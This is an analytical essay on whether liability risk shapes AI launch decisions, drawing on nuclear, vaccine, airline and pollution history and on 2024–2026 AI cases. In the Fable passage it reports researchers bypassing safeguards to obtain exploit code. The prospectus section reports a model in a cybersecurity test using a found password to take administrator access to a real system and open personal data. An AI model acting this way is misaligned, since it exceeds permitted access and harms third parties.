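At a closed meeting in March 1956, the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electric utility, said his company would build its reactor but not load the fuel until someone solved the liability problem. Other utilities said they would not even start building. A year later McCune told Congress that without a law, General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant it was building in Illinois for the utility Commonwealth Edison. He added that all of General Electric's civilian nuclear contracts had clauses that would halt work if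 the company could not get protection.

President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The act committed the government to pay up to $500 million in claims above the private insurance, and it capped the companies' liability at the sum of the two. A congressional staff director had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

The contract clauses are the best evidence that General Electric meant its threat, because it had put it in writing to its own customers. Other evidence suggests the threat was less firm. In 1955 Consolidated Edison said it was large enough to start without a government program, since its reactor would pose no danger for three or four years and insurers would probably have found a solution by then. When the first version of the bill failed in 1956, industry representatives assured Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic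 Energy Commission (AEC), that the delay would not impede their reactors. General Electric also received an operating license for its own experimental reactor in August 1957, shortly before the act became law, though by then the companies had good reason to expect it to pass.

According to AEC minutes, the agency's lawyer told the commissioners that a catastrophe was so unlikely that nobody could calculate its probability. The AEC therefore could not use the size of the risk to judge the companies' demand for government cover. Its staff concluded that the decision should depend on whether the companies would go ahead without the cover, which gave the companies a reason to say they wouldn't.

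In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory gave the Atomic Energy Commission rough estimates of how likely and how damaging a major reactor accident would be. The few experts who were willing to guess put a reactor's yearly chance of releasing large amounts of radioactive material outside its containment building between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The worst accident Brookhaven considered would kill about 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, or roughly $80 billion in today's money.

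Even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected property damage was only $70,000 a year per reactor, while insurers were asking Commonwealth Edison for $250,000 a year to cover Dresden. A utility willing to pay that premium would probably not have abandoned a profitable plant over the remaining risk if it weighed that risk by its expected cost. The companies may have distrusted the experts' guesses, which Brookhaven itself said had no demonstrable basis in fact. They may have feared ruin out of proportion to its probability. They may also have seen a chance to get protection for almost nothing, because the AEC's staff had at first proposed unlimited protection for a fee of $100.

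### The swine flu vaccine

After an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in early 1976, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The government asked four companies, including Merck, to make 200 million doses. Neustadt and Fineberg's *Liability* (1978), a chapter of the official study of the program, shows that the insurers refused first. On April 8, Merck's main insurer warned that covering the vaccine was infeasible at almost any price.

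In late May another maker, Merrell, broke off contract talks and demanded that the government pay most of its legal costs. Merrell was the smallest of the four, but the government was relying on it for a quarter of the supply. A month later the insurers' trade association told officials that none of the makers would get insurance. The makers refused to bear the risk themselves, even temporarily, and put off bottling the vaccine.

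The refusal ended any hope of vaccinating people in July or August. By late July, 100 million doses were sitting in vats, according to *Legislation*, the study's next chapter. Many officials had thought the makers were bluffing. Staff at the health department had argued for years that companies were leaving the vaccine business for reasons unrelated to liability. At a hearing in June, Representative Henry Waxman asked whether insurers were using the fear of a pandemic to "blackmail" the public into paying higher rates.

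Under pressure from Congress, the insurers proposed three insurance pools to cover the program, but only one proposal was complete, and its sponsors could find nobody to cover losses above $12.5 million per maker. They gave up on July 30. Two weeks later Ford signed a law that directed all claims to the federal government, which could then sue a maker to recover its costs. With that protection, the makers obtained $230 million of insurance, according to *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

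This is a weaker example of remote liability than it appears, because the insurers worried less about one enormous award than about defending the makers against a flood of claims, many of them baseless. Such a flood was fairly likely if most of the country got the vaccine. By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims totaling $3.16 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for $36,600 in all. An insurer might similarly refuse to cover a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users because of the cost of answering complaints, even if it thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

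### Airlines in September 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insuring an airline against liability for acts of war and terrorism cost about 2 cents per passenger, according to FlightGlobal. Insurers could cancel this cover with seven days' notice, and most of the major ones gave that notice on September 17. They offered a replacement at $1.25 per passenger, but it capped payments to people outside the aircraft at $50 million. Airlines had routinely carried $750 million or more, according to *War Risk Insurance*.

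The lower limit put the airlines' flights at risk. FlightGlobal reports that the banks and leasing companies that financed their aircraft required at least $1 billion of cover. Airports also had minimum requirements, and Wastnage reported that together these requirements could ground flights. According to the insurer MAPFRE, the airlines themselves considered the new limit insufficient and refused to keep flying under it.

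Governments acted within days. Spain, for example, agreed to cover liability above $50 million for 30 days, then extended this to the end of the year. The US Congress let the transportation secretary cap an airline's liability to people on the ground at $100 million for any terrorist attack in the next 180 days.

The threat to ground the world's airlines may have been weaker than it looked. Insurance Journal's *London Market To Cancel Airlines’ War, Terrorist Risk Cover* (2001) quotes a spokesman who said insurers did not intend to take away cover that airlines needed to operate, so they may mainly have wanted a much higher price. At least one lender also promised not to enforce its contracts' requirement that airlines carry this insurance. Ex-Im Bank, the US government's export lender, made this promise in a series of notices, at first until October 1, 2001, and eventually until September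 30, 2002. A government lender has political reasons to keep planes flying, but private lenders also had a reason to be lenient, because a grounded airline can't make its payments.

### Carcinogens, toxic waste and DuPont

Besides the testimony companies gave when they wanted help, three academic studies examine what companies did about liability when they weren't asking for anything.

Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied US companies that learned their workers had handled a chemical known or suspected to cause cancer. When the federal government adds a chemical to its list of carcinogens, some companies find out that they could face asbestos-style lawsuits many years later. Gormley and Matsa used a government survey of workplaces from the early 1980s to identify the industries that used each chemical. They then compared publicly traded companies in those industries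 with other publicly traded companies, before and after the government listed the chemical.

The exposed companies tended to respond by buying large, unrelated businesses that produced a lot of cash, especially if their own finances were weak. Share prices typically fell when they announced these purchases, which suggests that managers were protecting their own jobs and wealth at stockholders' expense. The managers had evidently noticed a distant liability and responded by expanding. An AI developer that feared a ruinous judgment might likewise raise more money or buy a steadier business without changing its launch dates, though victims would then have a larger company to collect from.

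Akey and Appel (2021) come closer to testing a liability shield in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. In 1998 the Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay for cleaning up pollution at its subsidiary's plant. The ruling changed little in parts of the country where courts already protected parents well, but parents elsewhere gained a lot of protection. Akey and Appel compared the two groups' toxic releases before and after the ruling, using plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency.

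Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from liability increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The plants appeared to be investing less in pollution control rather than producing more, and the effect was stronger where insolvency was a greater danger. If AI developers responded the same way, a liability shield would lead them to spend less on safeguards but not necessarily to train more models, though skipping tests would also let them release models sooner. But a chemical plant is much more likely to need a cleanup than an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, so we can infer little from the size of this effect about how firms respond to very unlikely liabilities.

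Shapira and Zingales (2017) examine a single decision by DuPont in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* For decades, the company released C8, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, from a plant in West Virginia. Internal documents it later had to hand over in lawsuits show that managers met in 1984 to discuss ways to cut the emissions. They recognized that the company could be liable, but noted that it was already liable for 32 years of past emissions, so only the additional liability from continuing should count. DuPont kept releasing C8 after the meeting.

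The pollution eventually cost the company around $1 billion. Shapira and Zingales estimate that continuing to pollute was still better for stockholders as long as the chance of getting caught was below 19%. One reason is that the costs came decades later. At the 8% annual discount rate used earlier for a manager's shares, $1 billion due in 2017 was worth only about $79 million in 1984.

DuPont's managers therefore seem to have considered the liability and gone ahead anyway. We know about this meeting only because the company ended up in court, and managers who cut their emissions in time would have left fewer documents for researchers to find. An AI developer could reason the same way about past liability. If it had already released several models that could help attackers, its managers might count only the extra liability from releasing another, which could look small.

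### Who had to agree?

Perhaps a remote risk of liability stops a company only when it needs the consent of an outsider with money at stake. DuPont needed no such consent to keep polluting, but an airline needed the leasing company that owned its aircraft to agree to each flight. A leasing company receives the same rent however much the airline earns, but it could lose the aircraft or be sued after a crash, so it has more reason than the airline to focus on the worst case.

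The airlines fit this explanation best. The vaccine makers fit it only partly, because they could still have bottled the vaccine without insurance but chose not to carry the risk themselves. The reactor companies fit it badly, because their insurers offered record amounts and it was mostly the companies that refused. General Electric did have a kind of veto over Commonwealth Edison, which needed General Electric to finish the Dresden plant, but General Electric was also a leading promoter of nuclear power.

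The pollution study shows that liability can also affect companies that need nobody's permission. The plants were free to spend less on pollution control, and they did so once their parent companies faced less liability. An outsider's consent may therefore matter more for whether a company goes ahead than for how careful it is afterward.

Low profits, rather than liability, may explain the refusals of 1957 and 1976. A management association's symposium concluded in 1957 that the atomic industry was unlikely to make quick profits for another decade, and its plants were sure to cost more than ones that burned coal or oil. The cost of delay in the earlier formula was therefore close to zero, so even a small expected liability could justify waiting. The vaccine makers also had little to lose by holding out, because their customer, the government, had no other source for that many doses. If this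 explanation is right, we shouldn't expect AI developers to behave the same way, because they have a lot of revenue to lose.

The airline case helps separate the two explanations, because a grounded airline loses money every day and can't sell the empty seats later. If profits alone mattered, the airlines should have kept flying with whatever cover they could get. The requirements of lessors, banks and airports better explain why they thought they couldn't. However, this is only one case, from the weeks after a disaster that had made the danger vivid to everyone, and governments stepped in early.

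All three cases may also exaggerate the effect of liability. Companies that go ahead without cover have no reason to testify about it, so a search for refusals will miss them. Each of these industries also provided something the government badly wanted, so a threat to stop was likely to bring help.

### Do AI developers need anyone's agreement?

Insurers can't currently stop frontier developers from training or releasing models by refusing to cover them, because no US law requires developers to insure against catastrophes. The companies have trained and released ever larger models with cover for only a fraction of what a disaster could cost. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that major insurers are trying out policies for small losses, such as those from chatbots that invent facts, while catastrophic risks often need state support. The lack of cover was a crisis for airlines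 because their contracts required it, but a developer without such a requirement can operate uninsured.

Compulsory insurance would change this, and the nuclear industry shows how much power it can give outsiders. Trout says nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. The utilities' own mutual insurer also requires its members to join a safety institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and this helped get the top executives fired. An AI insurer with that much influence could delay a launch.

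Lenders could demand insurance without a new law, as the aircraft lessors did. The lessors could ask for $1 billion of cover because insurers were selling it for pennies per passenger. But nobody sells $500 billion of cover for an AI disaster, so a lender that insisted on it would effectively be refusing to lend. Lenders are more likely to charge higher interest rates, as they did with California's utilities after the wildfires. Higher rates would affect scaling more than releases.

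Cloud companies come closest to having a veto, because a developer that rents its computing power can't train a model or serve customers without them. But in one reported case, the cloud company was the one in a hurry. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main cloud partner at the time, once had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval.

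This is not surprising, because cloud companies earn more when developers train larger models and attract more users, and several own shares in the developers they supply. A leasing company gains nothing extra when an airline flies to more places, but Amazon and Google gain when Anthropic grows. They also have rival models to launch. A lender would hesitate to ground an airline that owed it money, and even a worried cloud company might similarly hesitate to cut off a customer worth billions of dollars a year.

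Cloud companies might become stricter if they expected to be sued themselves. After a blackout like the one in the first section, the victims' lawyers would look for every defendant with money, and the company whose computers ran the model would be an obvious one. General Electric was in a similar position in 1957. It was not going to operate Dresden, but it could have been sued for designing and building it, so it put stop-work clauses in its contracts.

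The Price-Anderson Act removed that worry by protecting designers, builders and suppliers as well as the utilities. Trout's proposal to make AI developers exclusively liable would do much the same for the cloud companies that run their models. The risk would be easier to insure, but cloud companies would lose their main financial reason to check whether a model is safe before agreeing to run it. The insurers providing the compulsory cover would have to check instead.

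## Has legal risk delayed or changed AI launches?

Insurers and lenders can't yet stop a frontier developer from launching a model, so legal risk has to affect launches mainly through the developer's own decisions. Developers have often delayed, restricted or withdrawn AI products. The best evidence that legal risk was the reason would be a statement from the company, especially an internal one not meant for publication. An insider's account to a reporter is weaker evidence, and the mere fact that a lawsuit came before the change is weaker still.

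### Google, and the start-up its engineers founded

Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but didn't open a general chatbot to the public until March 2023. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up. The reason Dean gave was reputation, though Google's lawyers may also have worried about legal risk.

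OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before that meeting, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, less than four months after ChatGPT. Chatbots still invented facts, so the risk of embarrassment had hardly changed, but Google now stood to lose more by waiting.

Two of LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had already left Google because the company wouldn't release it. They founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI and Google, and other families later sued too. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed.

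In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reports that the company attributed the change at least partly to questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Character.AI and six other companies, and the day before the announcement, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Futurism points out that the announcement didn't mention the lawsuits against the company.

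The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but the evidence is circumstantial. A company in Character.AI's position would avoid mentioning them anyway, because the families' lawyers could quote any statement linking the change to the deaths. Fortune (2026) suggests that the new rules may also protect the company from further legal action. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families in January 2026, about 15 months after the first suit.

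### OpenAI and the deaths of users

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. It presented these changes as safety measures, and some of the work must have begun before the suit, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, sped them up.

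OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said very few users still chose it. The model was almost two years old by then, so OpenAI lost much less by withdrawing it than it would have by delaying a new model.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI used technology to stop conversations requesting copyrighted material, but not conversations about self-harm. If this is true, OpenAI had built stronger protection against the kind of claim that rich publishers were already bringing than against claims over self-harm. But the two problems differ technically, because a program can recognize a song lyric more easily than it can judge whether someone is in danger.

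OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

His parents' case is now part of a proceeding against OpenAI that began in February 2026, when a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Five of the first eight cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families are still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally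 responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

OpenAI faces suits in other courts too. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of the claims in those suits resemble ones that Meta had recently settled. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count five new private complaints that week in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

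None of this seems to have slowed OpenAI's releases. It began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous AI agents in ChatGPT, at the start of that October. The lawsuits seem to have influenced how ChatGPT treats young and distressed users much more than they influenced when OpenAI launches new products.

### Did OpenAI rush GPT-4o?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Raines allege that OpenAI moved the launch up to beat Google and compressed months of safety testing into one week. A suit over a murder-suicide also alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market, according to the law firm Benesch (2026).

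These are plaintiffs' claims, not court findings, but they have some independent support. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, before any of these suits, that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners on safety, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

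If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI gave up weeks of testing to be one day ahead of a rival. Longer testing of that kind might not have helped the Raines, because the compressed tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the lawsuits concern a chatbot that allegedly encouraged emotional dependence. In May 2024 nobody had yet sued over a teenager's death linked to a chatbot, so OpenAI's lawyers had no such case to cite.

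### Copyright claims

The clearest reported case of a launch delayed by legal threats involves ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. It launched Seedance 2.0, an AI video generator, in February 2026, and clips of famous actors and characters soon spread online. Within days, Disney, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance and Sony Pictures sent ByteDance letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyrights. The studios' trade association then sent its first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

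ByteDance reportedly postponed a worldwide launch of Seedance planned for mid-March and set no new date. The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* and TechNode (2026) both attribute the delay to copyright disputes, which The Decoder says ByteDance's legal team was working to resolve. But the story comes from The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes*, 2026). ByteDance itself had promised only to add safeguards.

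OpenAI had reacted just as quickly to a threat from one person. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like her, and her lawyers wrote to ask how OpenAI had made it. OpenAI paused the voice within days. Altman said the company did so "out of respect" for Johansson and that the voice was never meant to resemble hers. Removing Sky was also a small change to the product, because ChatGPT had other voices.

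Internal references to legal risk are rarer, but one emerged in Anthropic's dispute with authors. The company had downloaded millions of pirated books. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup quoted evidence that Anthropic had later become "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". It began buying and scanning printed books in 2024, before the authors sued, though it kept the pirated copies. The prospect of a claim therefore seems to have changed what Anthropic trained on.

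Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also had to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models. At trial, a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, or about $72 billion for those books.

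That liability could have ruined Anthropic, and a trial was only months away. The company settled and released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same month. A developer can therefore take a huge legal risk seriously and respond through settlements and changes in purchasing, without changing its release schedule.

OpenAI has also kept releasing models while fighting copyright suits, including one that The New York Times filed in 2023. Seedance may have been different because anyone could see Disney's characters in its videos, whereas copying during training is harder to see. The studios could also have asked a court for an injunction ordering the company to stop offering the product, which a cap on damages would not prevent.

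### Meta in Europe

In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, out of the European Union. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A month earlier, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Meta to stop training on Europeans' posts.

Meta openly cited legal uncertainty as a reason for withholding the model from the EU, which hardly any developer does. Its concern was regulators' fines, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue for breaking EU privacy law, rather than damages. Meta also had a reason to exaggerate, because it wanted looser rules and Europeans who couldn't get the product might pressure their governments. It released the model elsewhere on schedule, so the law affected where Meta launched the model but not how fast it built it.

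### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but declined to release it to the public. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organizations that maintain important software so they could repair such flaws first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company withheld the model largely because of these cyber skills, and that its own scaling policy didn't require it to do so.

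Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the danger of criminal misuse. Millions of people use its models, and criminals would very probably have used this one soon after a general release. Anthropic assessed less likely disasters separately and did not give them as the reason. It judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. It also rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

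Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. It had never run such a check before. Staff got access on February 24, six weeks before Anthropic officially announced the model.

The risk of liability could also have led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. After publishing evidence that the model could break into operating systems, Anthropic would have struggled to argue in court that misuse was unforeseeable. Concern about hacking victims or about lawsuits would each have been enough to justify the restriction, so we can't tell from the decision alone which one mattered. In explaining its decision, Anthropic cited only the potential harm to hacking victims.

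OpenAI has also held back models over fears of misuse. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for about nine months because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model with downloadable weights for more safety tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The model came out about three weeks later than planned, which is close to the short delay in the worked example, but Altman's stated reason was safety, not legal risk.

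Anthropic's restriction lasted nine weeks. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The launch came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares (Fortune, 2026).

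The share sale may have made Anthropic keener to launch, but in the month before release the company also doubled the number of people building safeguards. It annoyed customers by setting its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, strictly enough to refuse many harmless requests too, and by starting to keep Fable users' data for 30 days to detect attacks.

### The government order of June 2026

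On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

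The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. The administration said its concern was national security.

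The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from its rivals, could do the same. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new launches.

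*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Such a request would increase Anthropic's legal exposure, because a company that keeps selling a product after an official warning looks worse in court if someone is then hurt. If the report is right, this extra exposure wasn't enough to make Anthropic withdraw Fable voluntarily. But Anthropic thought the flaw was trivial, so it may have seen hardly any legal risk.

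The order worked immediately. If Just Security is right about its legal basis, a willful violation could have meant prison, and Anthropic could not have hidden a violation. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms for ordinary programmers. The government restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days.

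The intervention may also affect later launches. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that officials can test them before a broad release. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, speculated that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next launch for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. Such a loss would come within days of a launch, while the same executives were still in charge, and a cap on damages would not reduce it.

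### When does legal risk change a launch?

One plausible pattern is that developers respond to legal risk when claims are near, frequent and easy to trace to them:

| Decision | Main stated reason | Who names legal risk? | Legal threat at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google holds back LaMDA until 2023 | Reputation | Nobody | No similar cases |
| Meta keeps a Llama model out of the EU, 2024 | Unpredictable regulation | Meta, publicly | A regulator had already stepped in |
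| Anthropic moves away from pirated books, 2024 | "Legal reasons" | An internal document quoted in court | Millions of identifiable books |
| OpenAI adds safeguards for distressed users, 2025 | Users' safety | Nobody, but the timing fits | The Raine lawsuit |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, 2025 | Teenagers' safety and regulators' questions | Nobody, but the timing fits | Several lawsuits and a federal inquiry |
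| ByteDance pauses Seedance 2.0, 2026 | None given publicly | Two unnamed insiders | Letters from five studios |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Misuse by hackers | Nobody | No claim yet |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5, June 2026 | Government order | Anthropic, publicly | An order already in force |

The cases mostly fit this pattern. Whenever someone cited the law as a reason for a decision, an identifiable claimant or regulator could act within months. But claims didn't have to be frequent. A single regulator was enough to affect Meta's decision, and a single order shut down Fable.

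Frequent, near-term legal claims don't always delay launches either. OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits in October 2026 and kept launching products. Developers seem to prefer the cheapest change that deals with a claim, such as buying books, blocking a request or excluding one group of users. They delay a whole product when no cheaper change would deal with the claim, or when someone can order them to stop.

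An unlikely catastrophe differs from the legal threats in the table because nobody has been hurt, nobody has hired a lawyer to bring a claim, and no cheap fix would satisfy a claimant. None of these cases shows a developer delaying a launch because it might owe enormous damages for an unlikely disaster. Mythos comes closest because its misuse could have caused losses in the billions, but Anthropic considered that misuse likely enough to act on even without the threat of tort liability.

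### Why silence is weak evidence

A developer that delayed a model for fear of catastrophic liability would probably not admit it. Future plaintiffs could use the admission to show that the company knew of the danger. Attorney-client privilege also lets a company keep its confidential requests for legal advice, and its lawyers' answers, out of court. If a lawyer recommended two more weeks of testing, outsiders would see only the eventual launch date, and they seldom know the original one.

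If remote liability had influenced five launches, and each had a 10% chance of leaving public evidence, there would still be a 59% chance of finding none. Someone who initially thought liability was equally likely to have influenced all five launches or none should therefore lower the probability that it influenced them only from 50% to 37% after finding no evidence.

The comparison with copyright is also unfair. Studios and families publicize their claims and reporters look for the effects, but a disaster that hasn't happened has no plaintiffs to publicize it. The public record would therefore contain more examples of launches delayed or changed by immediate claims than by the risk of catastrophic liability, even if developers gave both risks equal attention.

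Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the families suing OpenAI can seek test results, launch schedules and ordinary emails between executives. They may learn why GPT-4o came out when it did. But their claims concern harm to individual users, so those records may reveal little about how OpenAI weighs the risk of a single $500 billion judgment.

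## Do developers' filings and safety rules treat liability as a reason to slow down?

Developers can keep their lawyers' advice private, but if liability matters to them, it should appear in some of the documents they must publish. Companies that sell shares to the US public must describe the main risks to investors, and large frontier developers must publish their rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's prospectus and safety policy are both unusually detailed, so they are good documents to check.

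### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus it made public on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that the company also listed attacks on infrastructure among the possible misuses of its models. The blackout in the first section would be an example.

Anthropic also warned that a severe incident could expose it to liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It added that the harm might exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of all insurers together. This fits Trout's estimate that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company. Anthropic is therefore aware of catastrophic liability and knows that insurance might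 not cover it.

Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if more testing seems necessary, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. The company therefore recognizes both expected liability and the commercial harm from delay. But a list of risks doesn't show how likely the company thinks each one is, or which would matter more to it if they conflicted.

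Anthropic acknowledged that commercial success, which depends on having the best models, could conflict with safety. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's warning that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic also disclosed a small-scale example of what this could look like. During a cybersecurity test, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to another organization's real system, where it changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

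The filing also discloses more ordinary legal costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance didn't fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that insuring directors and officers is becoming more expensive, and that Anthropic has uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal losses without a limit. Anthropic therefore seems willing to accept some unlimited legal risk when it helps the business. But it may expect only small claims under these contracts, and its decision to sign them is weak evidence of how it treats the risk of a $500 billion judgment.

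### Why a warning to investors is weak evidence

Stockholders who lose money can sue a company if its offering documents left out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Lawyers therefore warn about almost anything that could go wrong. Each warning is easy to add and helps the company argue later that investors knew the risk. Anthropic would have had this reason to mention catastrophic liability even if no executive had considered such liability when choosing a launch date.

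CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, as saying that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's is still unusually long, at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Microsoft has warned in its annual reports for years that problems with AI could lead to liability, but it has kept building data centers.

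The warnings do show legal risk affecting behavior in one respect. Anthropic responded to the threat of stockholder suits by writing 93 pages of warnings, which costs far less than delaying a model. Developers facing claims over copyright or users' safety also tended to choose the cheapest change that would deal with the claim.

The warnings could themselves be used in lawsuits against Anthropic. The company told investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Victims of a blackout, for example, could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic foresaw attacks on infrastructure. Anthropic published the warnings anyway, perhaps because stockholders are much more likely to sue after the share price falls than victims are to sue over a catastrophe.

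Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, complains that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harm to everyone else. The harm that appeared only in that second document would be roughly the harm Anthropic doesn't expect to pay for.

A prospectus can also make a company look less cautious than it is. Mills calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, but Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound normal. Investors might pay less for shares in a company that promised to give up profits. We therefore can't infer from the prospectus that Anthropic would put competition first, just as we can't infer that it fears damages.

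OpenAI has no comparable prospectus to check, because Altman put off its share sale.

### Who can delay a model at Anthropic?

Safety frameworks are better evidence than prospectuses because they are meant to govern decisions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or release. They then inform the board and the trust that elects most of its members.

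The board and the trust must approve the assessment themselves if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. This resembles the reasoning in Tan's model, where a company ignores a shared disaster because it expects its rival to cause one anyway.

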